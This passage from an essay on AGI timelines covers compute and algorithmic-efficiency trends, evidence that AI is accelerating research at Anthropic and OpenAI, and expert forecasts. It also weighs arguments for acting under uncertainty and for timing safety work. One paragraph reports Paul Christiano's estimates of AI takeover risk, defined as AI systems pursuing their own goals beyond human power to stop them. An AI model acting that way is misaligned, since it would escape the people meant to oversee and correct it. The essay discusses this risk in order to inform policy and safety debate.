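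Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this kind of comparison could not yield a date, because the number of operations a task needs depends on the algorithm. He said nobody knows the algorithm for general intelligence or has reason to think it would use operations as the brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with that much power. He also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away, a common distance for such forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, replied that the method was most useful for setting a rough upper limit. He reasoned that if evolution found intelligence by blind search, engineers with as much computation should be able to find it too.

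Yudkowsky's objection has held up well as a criticism of Cotra's single forecast date. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times Cotra's lowest comparison figure, but that training did not produce a transformative system. Algorithms also improved much faster than she had assumed.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI computers has grown at a similar pace. Second Thoughts puts the increase since the start of 2022 at a factor of 1,000, which is about fivefold a year.

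Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods let developers get the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI estimates this improvement from the trend in benchmark scores and data on how much compute went into each model. It calculates statistically how much of the rise in scores the extra compute explains, and attributes the rest to better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) used this approach and found that efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

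Because efficiency makes each operation count for more, the two rates multiply. Taking 4.5 as the growth in compute:

4.5 × 6 = 27

After one year, a developer could train a model equivalent to one trained with the old methods and 27 times as much computing power. After two years, the factor would be 729. At Cotra's assumed rate of improvement in algorithms, the computing power needed for a given result would have fallen by a factor of a little over two after three years. At a sixfold improvement each year, it would fall by a factor of 216.

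The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. Ho and a different group of colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, an efficiency gain of almost threefold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in compute gives combined growth of about 13-fold a year. A post on the website GreaterWrong, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, puts the combined growth at about tenfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found an even lower efficiency figure by direct experiment. They trained small models using each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

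One reason for the gap may be that some improvements work only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a new design that saves almost no compute in a small training run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of what leading models use, so their tests would have missed such gains. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, which may explain some of the gap. But if some efficiency gains depend on scale, the two rates are less separate than multiplying them suggests, because part of the sixfold figure would disappear if compute stopped growing.

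Computing power also helps after training. A reasoning model usually does better when it works on a problem for longer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some recent models keep improving well past the most computation they used on any one task during training. A company with enough computers can therefore get better results from a model it already has.

### What has driven the recent gains

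In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. These figures suggest that people who gave the usual reply had the emphasis wrong, since they generally had faster chips in mind.

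If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, those models used less than five times as much, more than three years later. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, they would have used more than a hundred times as much. This compares two different companies, the figure for one of them comes only from outside estimates, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Still, the published trend in training compute clearly doesn't describe how Anthropic's models improved.

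Kaplan's other evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Afterwards, companies use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, write code and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

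| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain the shape of the loss curve, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

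These numbers show that the largest recent improvement came from a new way of training models, without much improvement in how well they predicted text. Reinforcement learning still needs a lot of computing power, and so do the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Andrew Ng was right in 2015 that progress would take new ideas as well as faster chips, but researchers have kept finding new ideas, and companies with more people and computers can test more of them.

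Kaplan's figures therefore weaken the half of the reply about chips and strengthen the half about effort. They also imply that progress is harder to follow from outside. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, concludes in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would miss some of the most capable ones.

### AI that speeds up AI research

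If algorithms matter most, so does the supply of research effort, and AI systems now provide some of it. This newest version of the reply has much better evidence than the earlier one, which relied on the number of projects.

The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that scores on the capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given doubts about the index itself, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

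METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work since August and taken part in more than 90 percent.

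Employees' own estimates were far higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, with good reason. In its early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Later tools probably speed programmers up, but it is hard to establish by how much. METR (2026) found that its follow-up trial was missing some of the developers and tasks that AI may help most.

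There is also a simple reason why large gains in coding produce smaller gains in research. In July METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in the amount of code written at Anthropic would imply. In a standard economic model, total output rises by the increase in coding raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the result is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

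so research output per person would be 2.8 times as high. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The other half of the job, such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish, holds the total back.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, he argues, so a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by both people and AI. For progress to become 1.9 times as fast through labor alone, labor would have to rise to about 3.2 times its previous level. If computing power for experiments also doubled, labor would have to rise to only about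 1.8 times its previous level.

The acceleration is still real, but speeding up further would take more computers as well as better AI, so a shortage of computers could slow it down. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since the computers that run experiments are a separate expense from the final training of a model.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers work that is easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, few people who follow the subject expected a result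 this high. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

OpenAI's evidence is more mixed. Its agents' success rate on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI estimated this from its employees' ordinary work, not a controlled experiment, and employees may have changed which tasks they handed over. To keep their coding agents for three months, employees said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. In a small poll described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024.

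But the same researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its models have improved. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. The company's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its version of the capability index since August 2025, 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and models. Some of the agents' recent work will show up only in later models, but for now OpenAI's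 figures are weaker evidence of acceleration than Anthropic's.

### Diminishing returns and shortages

If ability rises with the logarithm of resources, as in Altman's formula, each further step takes ten times as much as the last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise notes that each step up in capability requires a multiple of the previous amount of compute. This is an objection to the usual reply, because steady progress then needs inputs that grow exponentially, and progress stops when they stop growing.

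Research has the same problem, since the easy ideas go first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still improved for decades because the industry kept hiring. AI companies may be able to expand their research workforce much faster by running more copies of a model. Suppose each doubling of total research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms r times. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even on a fixed stock of computers. If r is below 1, progress slows. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to tell which is true, and Davidson wants the companies to publish it.

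Even with a high r, work that AI cannot do would limit how much research speeds up. If AI made four fifths of research ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research would take 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and sees computing power as another possible constraint.

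Growth in computing power must slow eventually. The thousandfold increase since 2022 was possible partly because the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch its factories to making AI chips, which it can do only once. A training budget of $5 billion that tripled every year would pass $1 trillion in five years. If a business with $100 billion in revenue grew tenfold every year, its revenue would equal most of the world economy after three years.

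It is harder to predict when the slowdown will come than whether it will. In 2024 Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays from linking many chips together, and judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity and chips to run short first. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it was not confident. Companies have partly got around the shortage of human writing by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which helps most in the subjects where AI is already strong.

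A halt in the growth of computing power would not end progress by itself. In the earlier calculation, combined growth was 27-fold a year, and efficiency contributed a factor of six. The logarithm of six is slightly more than half the logarithm of 27, so if ability follows Altman's formula, progress would continue at about half its former speed. It would probably be even slower, because researchers would have fewer additional computers for experiments and could not use improvements that work only at larger scales.

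### When effort has failed

Large, well-funded efforts do fail. The Human Brain Project, one of the three largest on Baum's 2017 list, ran for ten years and cost about €600 million. It produced useful maps of the brain but nothing like a working simulation of a human brain. Nuclear fusion is harder to answer with the usual reply that AI is making steady, measurable progress, because fusion research made such progress too. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, researchers improved a standard measure of reactor performance about ten-thousandfold, but there is still no fusion plant that sells electricity.

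Unlike fusion, AI is useful before it is finished. A reactor that produces nine tenths of the energy it consumes is worth nothing to a power company, but a model that can do some of a programmer's work has millions of buyers, whose payments fund the next model. This makes the effort less likely to run out of money but no more likely to succeed, since a profitable technology can stop short of general intelligence.

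Having many teams try gives some protection against a wrong method. If ten teams each had a 10 percent chance of finding a way to AGI, and their chances were independent, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would succeed. But the leading companies all build language models and train them in much the same way, so if that method falls short, they will probably all be stuck. Yann LeCun's company is one exception. The small projects Baum listed took many different approaches, so in this respect they were a better hedge than today's few rich ones, though most were too small to get far.

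### Why the reply gives no date

Sustained effort, rising efficiency and AI's own contribution all push toward more capable systems, and nobody has identified anything that will stop them within the next year or two. But estimating when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how far there is to go. If AGI needs the equivalent of a thousand times the computing power behind today's best models, growth of 27-fold a year would get there in about two years. If it needs a trillion times as much, and computing power stops growing while efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, as Patel and Han's experiment implies, it would take more than forty years.

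The trends don't show which of these figures is closer, and Cotra's biological comparisons differed by a factor of 10^17. If AGI needs an idea that more computing power cannot replace, the calculation doesn't apply, although more researchers and machines than ever before would still be looking for the idea. The second premise requires the distance to be long and growth to be slow. The usual reply shows that growth has been fast, so someone who accepts the premise has to give a separate reason to think that the distance is very long or that growth will soon end.

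## Acting when the arrival date is uncertain

Nobody knows how far AI still has to go, so nobody can say with confidence whether AGI is near or far off. The argument for waiting depends on confidence that it is far off. If the argument's first two premises show only that AGI is probably far off, then it follows only that waiting will probably do little harm. That isn't enough to justify waiting, just as a homeowner isn't justified in cancelling fire insurance because the house probably won't burn down this year.

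It is more useful to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive within one year, five years or twenty than to predict a single date. A sensible plan has to account for all of these probabilities.

### Ord's case for a wide spread

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree about the arrival date. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years must think an equally well-informed person is very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although between equals this should happen about half the time.

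Suppose three forecasters who seem equally credible put the chance of AGI within five years at 60 percent, 15 percent and zero. A person who trusts them equally should take the average, 25 percent. To get down to 1 percent, that person would have to ignore the 15 percent forecast and give the 60 percent forecast a weight of one in sixty.

Many forecasters are also very unsure of their own dates. In March Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, meaning he saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by that year. His 80 percent range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. AGI could therefore come decades later than his median but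 only a few years sooner.

Ord's own probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive has the same shape but is wider. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. Ord can therefore agree both with people who warn that AI could transform the world in a few years and with people who reply that it will more likely take 10 to 20. He suspects that in many disputes about timelines, people are describing different parts of similar distributions.

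A single predicted date hides how uncertain a forecast is. Kokotajlo's March forecast gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the third, and 24 percent after that. By that forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord's argument assumes that the people who disagree are about equally credible. Someone could reject the argument by showing that one group is much better at predicting AI, but the record since 2021 is too mixed for any group to claim that.

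### Forecasts in late 2026

People who give dates for advanced AI are often forecasting different events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, including AI taking over AI research, human decisions ceasing to matter, and everyone dying. The forecasts below are also about different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
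| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals at most tasks in every non-physical occupation | about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do | 65% before 2028 |
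| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | about 33% within a year if developers do not slow down |

The researchers' forecast comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as the most recent large survey of experts and notes that its median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. The researchers answered before most of the progress of the past three years. Their answers also depended heavily on the question, as in the 2016 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of labor, the median was 2116.

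Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the researchers gave a 25 percent chance that machines would outdo people at every task, which would include AI research, by the early 2030s, but only a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

The expert panel is more recent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median year of 2050 for AGI, or 2047 among superforecasters. A system qualifies as AGI only if it is on sale and costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labor. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove that assumption lowers the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 from 50 percent to about 40 percent, and its chance by 2039 from 25 percent to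 about 20 percent.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI will progress. It expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours, but METR measured one of just over three hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

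DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg seem to agree on when AGI will arrive but define it differently. Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Legg's forecast is for "minimal AGI", which would not have to do anything so exceptional. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) calls his 65% figure provisional. In an earlier interview, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg expected AI capable of new scientific theories three to six years after minimal AGI. That would be in the early 2030s, a few years later than Hassabis expects AGI.

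Hassabis has brought his AGI forecast forward quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and that by May he was suggesting about 2030. He has said he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously, which is a reason to give his public dates a little less weight.

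The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts even faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that better coding agents had led Kokotajlo to move his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August he gave an even chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect such AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

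The latest change was mainly due to the speed-up that METR had found at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues had used a model that gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group. They then extended several recent trends in simple ways and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published in a hurry and warn that their modeling may contain errors. Their dates also depend on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain.

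Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him defining a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of this within three years. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that he thinks the odds would be about even if people built AI as fast as they could.

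These very short-term forecasts are not independent. Mowshowitz treats both Christiano's predictions and those of the AI Futures Project as reactions to METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of AI overthrowing a government within six months an outlier, even among people who worry about extinction. It also points out that these forecasters belong to a small circle and that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

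The different definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project forecasts a more capable system than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, yet expects it decades sooner. Ord's advice to spread probability over a wide range of dates therefore still applies, but anyone who gives METR's report some weight should put more probability on the next few years than they did in March.

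### Two misuses of uncertainty

Ord warns policy makers against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date they like best. He imagines experts telling a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. They also find it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, so the mayor carries on as if it will. The experts' uncertainty does not justify this, because the 20 percent risk remains.

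People who are alarmed about AI can make the same mistake by treating 2027 as settled, and Mowshowitz worries that some already do. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord thinks it probably will not clear up until the events are upon us, when only hasty, blunt responses will be possible.

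However, waiting for better information is often sensible. If instruments on the volcano would give a week's warning and evacuating the town takes a day, the mayor can wait for that warning before ordering people to leave. But if the town has only one road out and a second would take two years to build, the mayor has to start building it before any warning comes. So waiting works only for measures that can be completed within the warning period. Ord's claim that AI will give little warning is itself a forecast and could be wrong.

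The events of November 2026 support him so far. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median estimate for the arrival of an AI that could replace human researchers from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI published more modest figures thirteen days after that report, and Mother Jones reports that they encouraged critics who doubt there will be runaway AI progress. Informed people still disagree by decades, even with two of the most detailed studies published on the subject.

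### How small a chance is enough

A 20 percent chance of an eruption is clearly worth preparing for, but there must be some chance too small to bother with. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L in a disaster, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster, p, satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the second road would cost $2 million and prevent $100 million of losses in an eruption, it is worth building when the chance of an eruption is above 2 percent. This threshold varies from danger to danger because it depends on the cost of the measure and how much loss it would prevent. When a danger could kill everyone alive, the threshold is very low, provided the measure has some real chance of preventing those deaths.

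In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to show how little a person has to believe to take AI risk seriously. He posted it in January on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The argument has four premises.

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it will arrive within five years.
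2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, there is a credible danger that people will lose control of their future little by little.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of control. A 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

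He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. He does not specify the precautions, since he is answering people who think the subject is not worth discussing. The argument therefore does not show that governments should pause AI development.

The argument's 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, which is larger than the chance of disaster. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the overall risk would be one in a thousand, which is still very large for a risk of this kind. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet would destroy humanity's future in the next hundred years at about one in a million, and governments pay astronomers to look for such objects.

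A commenter called fergusq rejected the first premise. He argued that, of all the decades in which superintelligence might arrive, any particular one has much less than a 1 percent chance, so a higher estimate needs evidence. He thought recent progress provides no such evidence because language models are not on the way to AGI. For instance, he said they cannot identify which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. He added that most of the ideas behind them are old, and that the past decade's only major innovation was the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

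He also gave the example of Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose calculating machine. In the 1840s it excited the engineer Luigi Menabrea, and the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, came about a hundred years later.

Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has surprised nearly everyone and some experts think it could come soon. He doesn't think the example of Babbage's machine undermines his argument, because he claims only that there is a credible chance of superintelligence arriving soon. Even if 99 out of 100 such periods of excitement lead to a long delay, there is still a 1 percent chance each time.

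This is a good reply to the point about decades, since a low chance for an average decade is weak evidence about one in which companies are spending trillions of dollars on AI. But the reply does not address fergusq's main claim, that current methods are irrelevant to superintelligence and that somebody would have to discover something else entirely.

Suppose the chance of superintelligence within ten years is 25 percent if his claim is wrong and zero if it is right. If he is 95 percent sure of the claim, the overall chance is 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25 percent. To get below 1 percent, he has to be more than 96 percent sure. Marcus and LeCun, who have spent their careers on this question, also think language models will fall short, but other leading researchers think the models may not.

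The year's results have also made it harder to be sure, as fergusq is, that current progress is irrelevant to superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on games without instructions, which shows that a model can work out what it needs to learn, at least within a session. The larger problem for this view is that language models now do some of the research at AI companies. Even if superintelligence needs a completely new method, these models could help people find it sooner.

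David Mathers, another commenter, made a rough estimate without assuming anything about language models. He started with a 25 percent chance of AGI within a hundred years, or 2.5 percent a decade if spread evenly. He then cut that to a fifth for the coming decade, which gave 0.5 percent. This is below Chappell's threshold, but Mathers thought it was still worth worrying about, given what AGI could do. He admitted that 25 percent might be far too high, because nobody can reliably forecast technology a century ahead.

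The stronger part of fergusq's reply is that, even if the chance were 1 percent, nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist. He added that companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously. If he is right that safety work prevents nothing, L in the formula is zero and no probability is high enough to justify the work. Chappell said he did not know enough about safety research to answer. But this objection also depends partly on the claim about language models, because if AGI develops out of today's systems, researchers can already study its predecessors.

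### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Some people distrust any argument that combines a small probability with an enormous loss. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics usually object that the same reasoning would let anyone demand money to prevent a catastrophe they had just made up, and answer every doubt by making the catastrophe bigger.

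In the discussion of Chappell's post, the commenter Yarrow Bouchard made a similar complaint about relying on what intelligent people believe. She wrote that far more professors and scientists believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and that the stakes of Hinduism being true are also very large. She asked whether everyone should therefore give it more than a 1 percent chance of being correct. Mathers replied that AGI would not break any known law of nature, and that some of the world's most successful companies are trying to build it. He expects those companies to exaggerate, but thinks their achievements and their investors' money still count as evidence.

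The comparison with Pascal fails mainly because the probabilities in dispute are not tiny. The researchers whose median was 2047 still gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027. Superforecasters tend to be among the more sceptical groups. Even they gave an 8 percent chance that, in the next few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Specialists in AI forecasting gave 20 percent.

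People routinely act on much smaller chances than these, and this is rarely called a Pascalian wager. For example, aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

These are probabilities of rapid progress or of AGI, and the chance of catastrophe is lower. Someone who accepts all of them could still think the overall risk is tiny only if they also believed AGI would almost certainly be safe.

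A few critics think the chance of AGI is tiny. One commenter on the forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000. Suppose the chance is 10 percent if the commenter has misunderstood how AI is developing. Then the overall chance can be below one in 10,000 only if the chance of a misunderstanding is below one in 1,000. Hardly anyone is that reliable on a disputed question about future technology.

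People are also bad at estimating very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) mentions an earlier survey on existential risk in which changing the wording altered people's answers by a factor of 750,000. This is a reason to distrust both a sceptic's confident "one in 10,000" and an argument for action that depends on a probability that small.

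The comparison with Pascal fits better when one person is deciding how to spend a career. Even if the danger is large, a single safety researcher might reduce the chance of catastrophe by only one in a million. But if a thousand researchers each did that much and their contributions added up, together they would reduce it by one in a thousand. A government deciding whether to fund all thousand would be weighing that combined reduction, which in a world of eight billion people is equivalent to saving eight million lives on average.

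## Which safety work can be done early and which is better left until later

A thousand safety researchers can reduce the danger only if what they learn is still useful when AGI arrives. People who accept the third premise doubt that it will be, or think the same researchers would achieve more by starting later. Andrew Ng gave a version of this argument in 2015, saying the danger was too remote for him to know how to work on it productively. The argument is stronger for some kinds of safety work than for others.

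### The case for waiting

Advice about AGI written decades in advance might become outdated, as early advice about computer crime would have. Readers of the blogger Scott Alexander discussed this comparison in 2015. Computer crime is a serious problem that nobody has fully solved, but if Alan Turing had tried to prevent it in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards where German spies couldn't read them. He could not have planned for email or stolen passwords.

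Toby Ord had made the same point more generally a year earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and how anyone could reduce it. He imagined a researcher who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that another danger was more serious, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Later researchers might also have tools that made the work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

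He did not calculate this figure, but reaching it doesn't require extreme assumptions. Suppose an early project has an even chance of addressing the right danger, an even chance of using the right approach, and an even chance of being something nobody else would have done. One in eight such projects would be useful. If later projects would meet all three conditions, and better tools made researchers a quarter more productive, the early project would be worth a tenth as much as a later one.

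### Preparation that gains from an early start

Ord thought that people should begin with different work rather than do nothing until AGI was close. He gave four reasons why some work is worth more when done early.

Course setting is one kind of work that is better done early, because a group heading in the wrong direction loses less if it turns around soon. Ord's example was a movement that trains many specialists in one danger when it should be training people who could work on any danger. Each year of delay means more people have to retrain.

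Self-improvement is another kind of work worth doing early. Someone who earns a degree at 22 can use it for decades longer than someone who earns it at 60. Similarly, an organization that fixes its management early benefits for longer and is less likely to collapse before the danger arrives.

Growth can have a larger effect. Ord thought that an hour spent persuading people to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, because some of the recruits would recruit others. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or break it up. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he thinks founding it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

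The last reason is serial depth, which means that some work has to be done in stages, one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If making AI safe takes many discoveries that each depend on the one before, hiring more researchers at the end will not make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this reason, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years early, not decades.

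Money, political influence and trained people are useful even if the danger differs from what everyone expected. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on building them up, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a danger was real, win academic respect for the subject, or give a movement a focus. One reader supported the last exception, observing that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord later added that early research is also a hedge against the danger arriving sooner than expected.

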